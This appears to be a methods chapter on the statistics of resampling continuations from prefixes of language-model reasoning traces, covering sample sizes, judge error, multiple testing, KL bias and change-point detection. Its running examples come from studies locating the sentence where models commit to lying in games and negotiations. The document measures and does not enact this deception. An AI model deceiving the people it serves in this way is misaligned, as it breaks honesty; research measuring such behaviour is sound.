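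A unanimous result from very few continuations gives little information about a single prefix, though many such results together can still be informative. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, studied how often a model that has already reached a correct answer loses it by reasoning further. They drew four continuations from each of 379 prefixes at which a small model held the correct answer. At 348 of these prefixes, all four continuations kept the answer. For any one of those 348, that result is compatible with losing the answer 53% of the time. But across all 1,516 continuations, the estimated average loss was 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 2.2 to 5.2.

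Bayesian methods don't remove the difficulty with zero counts, because with so little data the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After no successes in 16 continuations, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean of 2.9%, while a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, gives 5.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that researchers should put what they know into the prior instead of choosing a supposedly neutral one. In a resampling study, that knowledge often includes results from neighbouring prefixes.

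### Merrill and Srivastava's test of the sampling budget

Merrill and Srivastava checked whether 50 continuations per prefix were enough for their deception study. They took 100 short deceptive traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the card game and drew 100 continuations at every sentence. They then repeatedly picked 10, 25 or 50 continuations from each set of 100 at random, without replacement, and compared the resulting estimate with the one from the full set.

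The table's third column corrects the measured error for a problem with this design, explained below. A reference jump of at least 0.3 counts as recovered if the smaller sample shows it within one sentence of the right place.

| Continuations | Mean error against the reference | Approximate error against the true p | Within 0.10 of the reference | Within 0.05 | Jumps recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
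| 10 | 0.103 | 0.109 | 59.8% | 36.0% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 0.058 | 0.067 | 81.2% | 54.5% | 88.2% |
| 50 | 0.033 | 0.047 | 96.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

Merrill and Srivastava conclude that 50 continuations recover nearly everything that 100 do, at half the cost. That is a fair description of the measurements, but the comparison flatters the larger samples. Each small sample is part of the reference it is compared with, so the two share much of their noise. The variance of the gap between them is

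p(1−p)·(1/m − 1/100),

whereas the variance of the error against the true probability is p(1−p)/m. At m = 100 the measured error would be exactly zero, although an estimate from 100 continuations is still off by 0.05 or so when p is near 0.5. At m = 50 the formula gives half the true variance, which means that the test understates the error by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The factor is 1.15 at m = 25 and 1.05 at m = 10.

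The published numbers fit this explanation well. Going from 10 to 50 continuations should reduce the true error by a factor of √5, or 2.2, but the shared noise should make the measured error fall by a factor of 3, which is close to the published factor of 3.1.

The share of estimates within 0.10 of the target is too high for the same reason. If a pool of 100 is evenly split, about 97% of samples of 50 drawn from it give an estimate within 0.10 of the pool's. But if the true probability is 0.5, only 88% of fresh samples of 50 come that close to it. To avoid this effect in their tests, Bigelow and colleagues excluded the samples they were evaluating from the reference.

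The jump recovery rates have the same bias, since noise in the full pool affected which jumps counted and the smaller samples shared at most half of that noise. The rates also leave out the opposite error, jumps that appeared in the small samples but not in the reference. Merrill and Srivastava do not report how many of these there were, but with ten continuations there were probably a lot.

The test used short traces, one model and one game, but the sampling error in p̂ depends only on p and m. A long agent trace with the same outcome probabilities would therefore give the same results. The average error would be smaller in a collection where most prefixes have probabilities near 0 or 1, and larger where many are near 0.5.

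### When the judge makes mistakes

More continuations reduce sampling error but do nothing about wrong labels. Two numbers describe a judge that answers yes or no. Its *sensitivity* s is the share of real lies that it labels as lies, and its *specificity* c is the share of honest texts that it labels as honest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show what these do to an estimated proportion. The judge reports a lie in a share s of the continuations that contain one and in a share 1−c of those that don't, so on average

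p̂ = s·p + (1−c)·(1−p) = (s + c − 1)·p + (1−c).

If a judge has a sensitivity s of 0.9 and a specificity c of 0.7, a true probability p of 0 is estimated as 0.30 and a true probability of 1 as 0.90. The estimate is too high when p is below 0.75 and too low when p is above it. Subtracting the estimate at one prefix from the estimate at another cancels the constant 1 − c, so the measured jump is (s + c − 1) times the true one. With this judge, a true jump of 0.50 is measured as 0.30.

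Even a good judge's errors can affect the conclusions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviews were similar, and checked it against known answers. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. A judge of lies with the same accuracy would shrink every jump by 16%. A true jump of 0.30 would be measured as 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3 that Merrill and Srivastava used. Once the model being studied was certain to lie, the measured curve would level off at 0.87. With a margin of 0.10, the researcher would never find a point of no return, however many continuations they drew.

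The factor s + c − 1 is called *Youden's J*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured it for two judges that marked two models' answers to hard exam questions. It ranged from 0.67 for one judge on maths answers to 0.09 for the other on biology answers. With a J of 0.09, a curve that truly rose from 0 to 1 would appear to rise by only 0.09.

If researchers know s and c, they can undo the average bias by solving the equation for p, a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

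corrected estimate = (p̂ + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

Dividing by J also enlarges the noise, so the corrected estimate needs more continuations for the same precision. When p is 0.5, it needs about 1.4 times as many for the judge of review comments and 2.7 times as many for the judge with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7. Error in s and c remains even with unlimited continuations. In the review study, the sensitivity was estimated from only 70 examples and has a standard error of 0.04, which gives the corrected estimate a standard error of nearly 0.05 when the true probability is close to 1. Reducing this error requires more human-labeled texts. Lee and colleagues give an interval that combines both sources of error, and a procedure for deciding how many positive and negative examples to label.

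The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Applying the same correction to both models could make the better model look clearly worse. The judge's error rates could also differ between prefixes of a single trace. Continuations from a late cut have more of their text in common, so a phrasing that confuses the judge can suddenly appear in most of them. Suppose the true probability of a lie is 0.8 at two successive prefixes and specificity is 0.95 at both, but the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.7 because the later lies are subtler. The measured probability falls from 0.73 to 0.57, so the model wrongly appears to become more honest. Checking some labels by hand on both sides of an apparent jump would catch this.

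Zero counts are especially risky with an insensitive judge. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, a judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction could not help, because the formula gives zero or a negative number when p̂ = 0. If a judge never raises false alarms but catches only one lie in five, zero reported lies in 100 continuations are consistent with a true probability as high as about 15%, instead of the 3% from the rule of three.

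Labels based on a game's rules avoid reading errors, but they can still miss what the researcher cares about. In one of Merrill and Srivastava's situations, a guide directs someone through a maze, and every move off a shortest path counts as deceptive. They acknowledge that this rule does not distinguish deceptive intent from a poor choice of route.

### Runs that produce no usable answer

Some continuations crash, exceed their token limit or give an answer that fits none of the categories. Leaving them out changes the estimated quantity from the probability of the outcome to its probability among the remaining runs. If the excluded runs differ from the rest, the result is biased, and extra samples make it more precise without removing the bias.

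The share of such runs can be large. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, 44% of reasoning traces hit a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 11% still hit a limit of 16,384. They found that traces which finish early are disproportionately correct, so dropping the unfinished ones would make the model look more accurate than it is.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) restarted a question-answering agent from 100 prefixes, with up to ten continuations each. The researchers excluded continuations with unparseable output, then dropped every prefix with fewer than five valid results, which left 87. Only about one continuation per nine prefixes was excluded as unparseable. The 13 dropped prefixes may well be the ones from which the agent tends to get stuck, which would make the remaining sample easier than the original.

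Bigelow and colleagues instead kept an "Other" category alongside the four possible answers to each question, so that every continuation counted towards the total. A study can also report the range of success rates possible given the unfinished runs. If 48 of 100 continuations give the right answer, 12 give a wrong one and 40 never finish, the success rate among finished runs is 0.80. Counting all the unfinished runs as failures gives 0.48, and counting them all as successes gives 0.88. Drawing 1,000 continuations instead of 100 would not narrow that range. A higher token limit would narrow it by letting more runs finish.

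## Telling a real change from noise between prefixes

In the parcel example, 6 of 20 continuations from cut 5 contained a lie, and 13 of 20 from cut 6. The observed jump is 0.35. Because the two sets of continuations are independent, the variances of the two estimates add up:

standard error of the jump = √(p₁(1−p₁)/m + p₂(1−p₂)/m).

With 50 continuations per prefix and both probabilities near 0.5, each estimated probability has a standard error of about 0.071, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.10. An observed jump of 0.10 between two prefixes would therefore not be surprising even if the true probability had not changed.

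Successive jumps share a prefix, so an error in the estimate at that prefix affects both. If the estimate is too high, the jump into the prefix is too large and the jump out of it is too small by the same amount. A spike that lasts for a single prefix is therefore more likely to be noise than a rise that persists.

### How many continuations a jump needs

The usual test reports a change when the observed jump exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time if there is no change. A study also needs a good chance of detecting a change that is there. This chance is the test's *power*, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach it, the true jump has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, or 2.80 in all. Setting the jump Δ equal to 2.80·√(0.5/m) and solving for m gives

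m ≈ 3.92/Δ² continuations per prefix.

Detecting a jump of 0.3 takes about 44 continuations per prefix, detecting one of 0.1 takes 392, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 39,200. At the invented prices used earlier, generating the text for a sentence-by-sentence curve of a 5,000-token trace would cost $275 for a jump of 0.3, $2,450 for 0.1 and $245,000 for 0.01.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a maths solution changed the probability of its final answer, with 50 continuations per step. They calculate that comparing two sets of 50 gives 80% power to detect a jump of about 0.28 when the probability is near 0.5, the worst case, and about 0.17 when it is near 0.1.

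### Fisher's exact test

The formula treats the noise as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for small samples and for probabilities near 0 or 1. Fisher's exact test avoids this approximation by counting the possible splits. In the parcel example, 19 of the 40 continuations from the two cuts contain a lie. If sentence 6 made no difference, any 20 of the 40 were equally likely to be the ones from cut 5. Of all the ways to pick 20, 2.8% include six or fewer continuations with a lie, and another 2.8% include 13 or more. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if sentence 6 made no difference, is therefore 0.056.

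The normal approximation gives 0.027 for the same counts, so whether the jump is significant at the 5% level depends on the test. With ten continuations per prefix, the exact p-value is 0.087 for a rise from 0 to 4 and 0.033 for a rise from 0 to 5. With small samples, the exact test's actual rate of false alarms is often well below 5%, so a researcher who uses it needs somewhat more continuations than the formula suggests.

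### Searching many boundaries

So far, the researcher has picked one boundary in advance. A study looking for the turning point of a trace tests every boundary, and each test is another chance of a false positive.

Chance alone produces a jump of more than three standard errors 0.27% of the time, counting both rises and falls. Over 14 boundaries, that gives 0.038 false alarms per trace, or about one every 26 traces. Over 1,000 token positions, it gives 2.7 per trace. Counting only rises halves these rates. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which raises the number of continuations needed per prefix for 80% power.

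| True jump | One boundary chosen in advance | 14 boundaries | 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 78 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 176 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 392 | 705 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 39,200 | 70,500 | 120,000 |

Correcting for testing 1,000 positions instead of one requires only about three times as many continuations at each position, though there are also far more prefixes to sample.

The parcel example has nine boundaries between sampled cuts, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0056. The rise at sentence 6 has a p-value of 0.056 and the rise at sentence 8, from 12 lies to 19, has one of 0.020, so neither passes. Yet the overall rise, from 4 lies at the start to 19 at cut 9, would occur by chance about twice in a million experiments. The 200 continuations show that the lie became much more likely, but not at which sentence.

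The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, and its cut-off loosens as more tests give strong results. This helps little when a trace has only one real jump. With 300 boundaries, that jump must still have a p-value below 0.05/300, which requires an observed jump of about 0.38 at 50 continuations per prefix.

Du and colleagues simulated the trade-off between detecting real changes and avoiding false alarms, using 50 continuations per step. A test for jumps larger than 0.1 detected a true jump of 0.2 about 40% of the time, but it also flagged a jump in 14% to 25% of traces where nothing changed. Adding the Benjamini–Hochberg correction reduced false alarms to at most 0.2% of these traces, but it also reduced the chance of detecting the true jump to below 5%. Their own method avoids this trade-off by pooling neighbouring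 prefixes.

In *Forking Paths*, Bigelow and colleagues fitted a model to the whole curve instead of testing each boundary. They reported a change only if a curve with at least one break was more than nine times as probable as one without.

### The largest jump is usually an overestimate

A researcher who reports the largest jump in a trace has selected it partly for its noise. Suppose the outcome probability is 0.5 at every prefix, so every true jump is zero. With 50 continuations per prefix, the largest of 14 observed rises will still average roughly 0.17, and the largest of 1,000 roughly 0.32.

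A study that reports only observed jumps above a cut-off also exaggerates the real ones. If the true jump is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.3, the observed jump exceeds the cut-off in about 16% of experiments and averages 0.35 in those.

Du and colleagues measured this effect on real traces. They randomly split the 50 continuations from each prefix into two halves, flagged steps using one half and checked them against the other. Depending on the model and the outcome studied, only 10% to 36% of the flagged steps passed again. With 25 continuations per half, even a true jump of 0.3 would pass the ordinary test only about 56% of the time, so a failure to replicate doesn't prove that a jump was false. The sizes of the jumps are better evidence, because in the second half they averaged only 0.15 to 0.59 times their size in the first. The direction agreed in just 51% to 69% of cases, and chance would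 give 50%. The results were worst for the model that reasoned at length, whose traces had the most steps to search.

Drawing fresh continuations from both sides of the chosen boundary, and estimating the jump from those alone, corrects the exaggeration. Averaging them with the old ones would keep part of it. With 50 per prefix, this takes 100 continuations, compared with 750 for a search over 15 prefixes. The test is also a single planned comparison again, so 44 continuations per prefix are again enough for a jump of 0.3. Ko and colleagues drew fresh samples in this way for their token-level drops. The search may still have picked the wrong boundary, so it is worth resampling one or two neighbouring boundaries as well.

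### The threshold of 0.3

Merrill and Srivastava chose 0.3 as their threshold for a large jump because it is three standard errors in the worst case with 50 continuations per prefix. They describe this threshold as conservative.

Noise alone can't explain why 16% to 58% of deceptive traces passed the threshold. Over 14 boundaries, noise would produce a false rise in about 2% of traces if the probability stayed near 0.5 throughout, and in fewer if it didn't. The search kept sampling where the observed jump was largest, which might raise that rate to several percent, but not to 16%. But only 2.0% of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's deceptive traces passed the threshold in the job-offer negotiation, and only 2.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's did in the investment setting, so noise could in principle account for most of those traces.

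Smaller real jumps are the bigger problem because they are more common. About two thirds of the rises above 0.1 that Merrill and Srivastava observed were between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose 100 traces contain a true jump of 0.2 and 20 contain one of 0.35. About 16 of the smaller jumps and 14 of the larger ones will pass the threshold, so more than half of the reported jumps are really below 0.3. About half of the true jumps of exactly 0.3 will also fall below the threshold. The published share is therefore a reasonable measure of how often observed jumps exceed 0.3, but the share of true jumps above 0.3 could be higher or lower.

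There is some independent evidence that the detected sentences matter. Merrill and Srivastava showed people 100 traces, each cut off either just before or just after the detected sentence and judged by five people. By majority vote, people expected deception in 26.1% of the traces without the sentence and 78.7% of those with it. This shows that the sentences tend to make the lie apparent, but a sentence can do that even if the model was almost certain to lie anyway, so the test is weaker evidence of the size of the jump.

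A direct check would be to draw 50 fresh continuations from just before the detected sentence and 50 from just after it, in each of 500 traces. This would take 50,000 continuations, only about 0.05% of the number in the corpus.

### Scores that are always positive

*Thought Anchors* measures a sentence's importance in a different way. Maths problems can have many wrong answers, so Bogdan and colleagues compare the full distribution of final answers with and without the sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

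KL = Σ P(a)·ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

P(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a when the model writes a new sentence, and Q(a) is the share when it keeps the original. The score is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Two finite samples are rarely identical even if they come from the same distribution, so sampling noise raises the score on average.

Suppose two answers each have a 50% chance, with or without the sentence, and a researcher draws ten continuations each way. If one answer comes up six times without the sentence and four times with it, the KL score is 0.081. If the counts are reversed, the score is still 0.081. Over many sentences, the jumps of −0.2 and +0.2 would cancel out, but the KL scores wouldn't because they are both positive.

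The average size of this bias is easy to approximate. For small differences, KL is about half the sum of (P(a)−Q(a))²/p(a), where p(a) is the true probability of answer a. Noise makes each squared difference 2p(a)(1−p(a))/m on average, so with c possible answers and no real change

average KL ≈ (c−1)/m.

With five possible answers and 100 continuations per set, sampling noise alone gives a score of 0.04. A real change in one answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.64 in a two-answer problem gives the same score.

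The version of the score that uses only continuations with a different new sentence is more prone to bias from small samples. If ten continuations qualify on one side and there are 100 on the other, the bias is about 0.22, as much as a real change from 0.50 to 0.80 would produce, although the approximation is rough for such small samples. Bogdan and colleagues likewise warn about estimates from fewer than ten continuations. KL also becomes infinite if an answer appears without the sentence but never with it, unless the researcher adds a small amount to every count, and the result then depends on that amount.

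The bias probably doesn't entirely undermine their main finding, that sentences which plan or express doubt matter more than sentences which calculate. When the model rewrites a calculation, it usually produces something similar, so calculations have fewer usable continuations and should get more upward bias. But sentences written while many answers are still possible also get more upward bias, which could favour planning.

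To correct for the bias, a researcher can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets, compute the score, and repeat. The average score over these shuffles estimates the part due to noise. Du and colleagues also object that KL does not show whether a sentence made the answer more or less likely, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. This correction would not address either objection.

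Any measure of total movement has the same problem. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues add up the distances between successive answer distributions, each estimated from 16 continuations. If two answers stay equally likely, noise alone contributes about 0.14 per step, or about 5 over the 37 steps of a 600-token trace. A real change from certainty in one answer to certainty in another adds only 1. The noise disappears when the model always gives the same answer, so confident models will appear to move less. This may explain part of their finding that the most accurate combinations of model and task had the least movement per step.

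### How much change a trace can hold

The true jumps in a trace satisfy constraints that help in judging whether an observed curve is plausible. The simplest, from the parcel example, is that the jumps add up to 1 − p(0) if the outcome occurs and to −p(0) if it doesn't.

Starting probability affects comparisons of models by their share of traces with a large jump. If a model starts with a 90% chance of lying, that probability has a net rise of only 0.1 in its deceptive traces but a net fall of 0.9 in its honest ones. Some of Merrill and Srivastava's results are consistent with this effect. GPT-OSS-20B had a large rise in 16.0% of deceptive traces and a large fall in 71.0% of honest ones. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the maze, the shares were 81.8% and 1.6%. Differences in starting probability could produce this pattern even if the models' decisions were equally abrupt.

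For an agent, part of a jump between prefixes may come from the environment. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) divides the result of a run into the average result from the start, the effects of the agent's actions, and the effects of chance events in the environment. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) divides the variance in a similar way, and the environment's part is zero if each action has only one possible result. Ending a prefix between an action and the tool's reply would separate the effect of the action from that of the environment.

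If the base trace is an ordinary random draw from the same model and settings as the continuations, the outcome probability is a *martingale*, meaning its expected next value equals its current one. Suppose p(k) is 0.30 and the next sentence has a 30% chance of raising it to 0.65. The other possible sentences must then lower it to 0.15 on average, because 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30. Zhou and colleagues prove the martingale property for any fixed way of continuing a trace. It holds even when further reasoning tends to improve or damage the model's current answer, because p(k) already accounts for that tendency.

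It follows that earlier jumps do not predict the direction of later ones. If we square the sum of all jumps and average over traces, the products of different jumps therefore average to zero, and only the squares remain. The sum of the jumps is the outcome minus p(0), and the average square of that is the variance of a yes/no outcome. As *BRIAR* (2026) shows in a proof about reasoning trees,

expected sum of squared jumps = p(0)·(1−p(0)).

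If a trace starts with probability p of a given outcome, the squared changes in that probability along the trace add up to at most p(1 − p) on average, which is never more than 0.25. A jump of 0.3 has a square of 0.09, so traces can contain at most 2.8 jumps of that size on average, or 1.8 if the starting probability is 0.2. A single trace can have more, but if a study finds five such jumps in a typical randomly drawn trace, many of them are probably noise.

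The expected total of the squared jumps is the same at any granularity. If it is spread evenly, each jump is about 0.13 over 14 boundaries and about 0.016 over 1,000 tokens. Detecting a jump of 0.016 would take around 16,000 continuations per prefix, so token-level studies can find change only where it is concentrated in a few tokens.

The limit also shrinks as a trace's outcome becomes more certain. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), a study of how people revise their beliefs, states that the expected sum of squared changes between any two times equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured here as p(1−p). Once the probability of a lie reaches 0.95, the remaining uncertainty is only 0.0475, enough for about one jump of 0.3 in every two traces.

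Observed jumps have to be corrected before anyone compares them with these limits. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the rule to the stated beliefs of AI agents, notes that measurement noise adds twice its variance to every squared step. With 50 continuations and p near 0.5, that is 0.01 per boundary, so 25 boundaries without any real change would seem to use up the whole 0.25. Subtracting p̂(1−p̂)/(m−1) for each of the two prefixes removes this excess on average. If the corrected total over many randomly drawn traces is still too high, the continuations probably differ from the base traces in some way, such as their token limit or temperature. (Merrill and Srivastava's main text gives a temperature of 0.7, while an appendix names 0.5 as the setting used throughout.)

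Most studies of deception don't draw their base traces at random. They select traces that ended in a lie, and in these the probability tends to rise at each step simply because of the selection. The limit on squared jumps is looser as well. Deceptive traces make up a share p(0) of all traces, and the honest ones can't contribute less than zero, so the average for deceptive traces can be as high as p(0)(1−p(0))/p(0), or

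1 − p(0).

With a starting probability of 0.2, this allows an average of up to 8.9 jumps of 0.3, instead of 1.8. Merrill and Srivastava kept one deceptive and one honest trace from each situation, so we can recover the original rule by weighting the deceptive trace by p(0) and the honest one by 1 − p(0). This gives the average for random traces, provided p(0) comes from all the runs and not just the two they kept.

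For base traces that always take the most likely token, as in *Forking Paths*, the jumps still add up to the outcome minus p(0), but the limit on the sum of their squares no longer applies. For example, p might be 0.5 until the most likely token, with a probability of 0.6, raises it to 0.7. At the next position, the most likely token, also with a probability of 0.6, might lower it back to 0.5. If this pattern repeats for 20 tokens, random sampling would follow it only about four times in 100,000, but a trace that always takes the most likely token follows it every time, and its squared jumps add up to 0.8.

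## Choosing the spacing of prefixes and pooling their samples

Cutting a trace more finely shows more precisely where the outcome probability changed, but it also divides the same total change into smaller jumps, which take far more continuations to detect. Researchers can space the cuts more widely, which locates changes less precisely, or pool samples by estimating p(k) from the continuations of several neighbouring prefixes.

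### Tokens, sentences and steps

The smallest possible spacing is one token, because a model writes one token at a time. In *Forking Paths*, Bigelow and colleagues found that single tokens in unexpected places, including punctuation marks and space characters, changed the outcome. Cutting after every sentence would show that a sentence mattered, but not that a comma in it was responsible. That detail is important for intervening at the exact token, as Ko and colleagues did when they trained models to avoid the individual tokens at which a correct answer became less likely. Cutting after every sentence is usually enough to find which thought led to a lie.

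Bogdan and colleagues cut traces by sentence because sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps of reasoning. Their traces averaged 29 tokens per sentence, so cutting by sentence needs 29 times fewer prefixes than cutting by token. With 100 continuations per prefix, a trace of 4,208 tokens requires about 30 million generated tokens instead of 885 million.

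Sentences vary in length, however, and some models write longer ones than others. In the study by Merrill and Srivastava, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 9 words per sentence of reasoning and the other three models about 14. If the probability of a lie rises steadily, it rises less over a shorter sentence, so the rise is less likely to pass a threshold of 0.3. GPT-OSS-20B did have the lowest share of deceptive traces with a large rise. But it also had the highest share of honest traces with a large fall, so sentence length can't be the main explanation. Comparisons between models would still be safer if studies also reported spacing in tokens.

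For agents, the natural unit is a step, which consists of an action and the result that the tools return. Shen and colleagues first restarted their coding agents after every fifth step up to step 50, and after every tenth step beyond that. A typical run had about 60 steps, so this required about a dozen prefixes. They then sampled more closely where the success rate fell. In simulations based on their measured curves, the whole procedure found the exact step with the largest drop 28% of the time, and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. A version that started with fewer prefixes did equally well with 230 continuations instead of 276. Many failed runs had several small drops of similar size, so noise made it hard to identify the largest.

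### What a chunk can hide

When a researcher compares only the two ends of a chunk of text, a fall and a recovery inside it cancel out. In the competition problem described earlier, the probability of a correct answer dropped sharply twice before it recovered. A chunk that began just before the first drop, at 0.69, and ended after the recovery, at 0.80, would show a rise of 0.11.

Ko and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had estimates at every token of 1,610 traces, which contained 709 sharp single-token drops. They looked for drops again using only every 4th, 8th, 16th or 32nd estimate. *Recall* is the share of the single-token drops that the coarser search found, and *precision* is the share of flagged chunks that contained such a drop.

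| Tokens per chunk | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.7% | 60.2% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 60.8% |
| 16 | 35.9% | 62.1% |
| 32 | 34.5% | 62.3% |

They attribute the misses to drops that recover within a chunk, and the false alarms to small drops that add up. Both surely occur, but the recall figures probably exaggerate how much real change a chunk hides, because some of the 709 drops may be noise. With 64 continuations per token, their test raises a false alarm at about one position in 320 when the true probability stays near 0.5. The coarser search doesn't detect such a false drop unless it lies at the edge of a chunk.

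Their fresh continuations suggest that this happened. Only drops of at least 0.18 could pass the test, yet in Gemma-3-4B's incorrect traces on MATH500, success rates just before and just after the first drop differed by only 0.09 in new samples. For Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems the difference was 0.02, though from only four traces. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems it was 0.37, which means many of the drops are real. Recall also hardly declines between chunks of 4 and 32 tokens. Longer chunks leave more room for recoveries, so they should miss many more drops if recoveries were the main cause of the misses.

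The false alarms are less serious than the name suggests, because the model did lose much of its chance of success in those chunks. They count as errors only because the aim was to find single tokens, and the loss in each chunk was the sum of several small drops.

### Gradual change and the cube of the spacing

Suppose that the outcome probability rises by the same amount s with every sentence. Between two cuts that are w sentences apart, it rises by s·w. By the power formula from the previous section, detecting that rise takes

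m ≈ 3.92/(s·w)² continuations per cut.

A trace of n sentences has about n/w cuts, so the whole trace takes

continuations ≈ 3.92·n/(s²·w³).

Halving the spacing therefore multiplies the number of continuations by eight, because there are twice as many cuts and each needs four times as many. The number of generated tokens also grows eightfold, since the average continuation is about half as long as the trace, whatever the spacing.

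The table compares two traces of 95 sentences, with 20 tokens in each sentence. In the first, the probability of a lie rises by 0.01 with each sentence, from 0.05 to 1. In the second, one sentence raises the probability by 0.6 and the others barely change it.

| Sentences between cuts | Cuts | Gradual: continuations per cut | Gradual: total | Gradual: generated tokens | Abrupt: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
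| 30 | 4 | 44 | 176 | 176,000 | 44 |
| 10 | 10 | 392 | 3,920 | 3.9 million | 110 |
| 1 | 95 | 39,200 | 3.7 million | 3.6 billion | 1,045 |

At the invented price of $10 per million generated tokens, the gradual curve costs $1.76 with cuts every 30 sentences, $39 with cuts every 10 and nearly $36,000 with a cut at every sentence. (The totals depart slightly from the cube rule because the number of cuts has to be whole.)

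The version with the fewest samples shows a rise of about 0.3 in each 30-sentence chunk, but it can't show that the rise was gradual, because one decisive sentence in each chunk would produce the same four estimates. With cuts every ten sentences, each chunk rises by 0.10, and the 95% interval for that rise extends to about 0.17. A single sentence could still have raised the probability by more than 0.17, but only if other sentences in the same chunk lowered it. For most purposes this is enough to call the change gradual, and estimating each sentence's effect separately would take about 900 times as many samples.

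Much of that expense comes from treating every sentence as a separate question. If the researcher is willing to assume that the curve is a straight line, a single continuation from each of the 95 sentences estimates its slope with a standard error of about 0.002. A slope of 0.01 would then be clearly visible from 95 continuations in total. More generally, fitting a line to a window of w sentences, with m continuations from each, gives

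standard error of the slope ≈ √(3/(m·w³)).

Pooling lets a study detect broad trends with few continuations, but the number needed still grows with the cube of the resolution, so fine detail requires many. Detecting the slope separately in every window of ten sentences would take about 22,000 continuations if they were spread evenly. Comparing the ends of each window takes only 3,920, because continuations from the middle add little information about the slope.

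### When the change is abrupt

An abrupt change takes far fewer samples to find. The jump of 0.6 in the table's last column is the same size at any spacing, so 11 continuations per cut are always enough (or a few more with an exact test), and the total grows only in proportion to the number of cuts. Wider spacing only makes the jump's position less precise. With four cuts, the researcher can locate it only to within 30 sentences.

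The best spacing therefore depends on the shape of a curve that researchers have not yet measured, and published results differ on what shape to expect. Merrill and Srivastava describe deception curves that are flat for long stretches and then change sharply at a few sentences. Macar and colleagues found that the influence of a hidden hint usually built up over the whole trace. Shen and colleagues called a failed run a "cliff" if at least half of its loss occurred between two neighbouring sampled steps, and otherwise an "erosion". For their main agent, 17 of 47 failures were cliffs and 30 were erosions.

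These labels depend on the spacing too. If the sampled steps are further apart, each interval contains more of the total loss, and an erosion can be labeled a cliff even though the agent did the same thing. A claim that a decision was abrupt needs a unit, such as "within one sentence" or "within ten steps".

### Dividing a curve into segments

If a curve really is flat for long stretches, the continuations from all the prefixes in one stretch estimate the same probability, and a researcher can add them together. The difficulty is to find where each stretch ends. *Change-point detection* does this by giving every possible division of the curve a cost and choosing the cheapest:

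total cost = sum of the segment costs + β × (number of change points).

A segment scores higher the worse a single probability fits its counts. A common score is −2 times the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the counts' probability under the best-fitting probability. Adding segments never worsens the fit, so the penalty β is needed to prevent a change point at every random fluctuation. The Schwarz criterion, a standard choice, sets β to the number of parameters that a change point adds, times the logarithm of the number of observations.

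In the parcel example, if all ten prefixes are treated as one segment, with 90 lies in 200 continuations, twice the negative log-likelihood is 275.3. A change point at sentence 6 reduces this to 210.7, and a second at sentence 8 reduces it to 196.8. The best third change point reduces it by less than 1. Each change point adds a position and a probability, so the penalty β is 2·ln 200, or 10.6. Only the first two reductions are larger than β, so the best division has two change points.

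| Cuts | Lies | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 27 of 120 | 0.225 |
| 6 and 7 | 25 of 40 | 0.625 |
| 8 and 9 | 38 of 40 | 0.950 |

The previous section compared neighbouring cuts and corrected for nine tests, and the same 200 continuations were too few to establish either jump. With pooling, the evidence for a change at sentence 6 is 27 lies in 120 continuations against 25 in 40, instead of 6 in 20 against 13 in 20. The exact position of the change is less certain. Moving it to sentence 5 makes the counts about twelve times less probable, which is strong evidence for sentence 6 but not proof.

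Finding the cheapest division looks like a huge search, since ten prefixes already allow 512 divisions and 300 allow more than 10^89. Dynamic programming avoids most of the work. Let F(s) be the lowest cost for the first s prefixes and C(t+1, s) the cost of a single segment from prefix t+1 to prefix s. The last segment has to start somewhere, so

F(s) = minimum over t < s of [F(t) + C(t+1, s) + β].

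The program computes F for one prefix, then two, and so on, reusing the earlier results. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of prefixes. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, showed how to speed this up with a method called PELT. If F(t) + C(t+1, s) is already at least as large as F(s), then t can never again be the best place for the last change, so the program can discard it. This holds for the log-likelihood cost, but other costs may need an added constant. PELT finds the same answer as the full search. Its expected running time is proportional to the amount of data, provided that change points keep occurring as the data grow.

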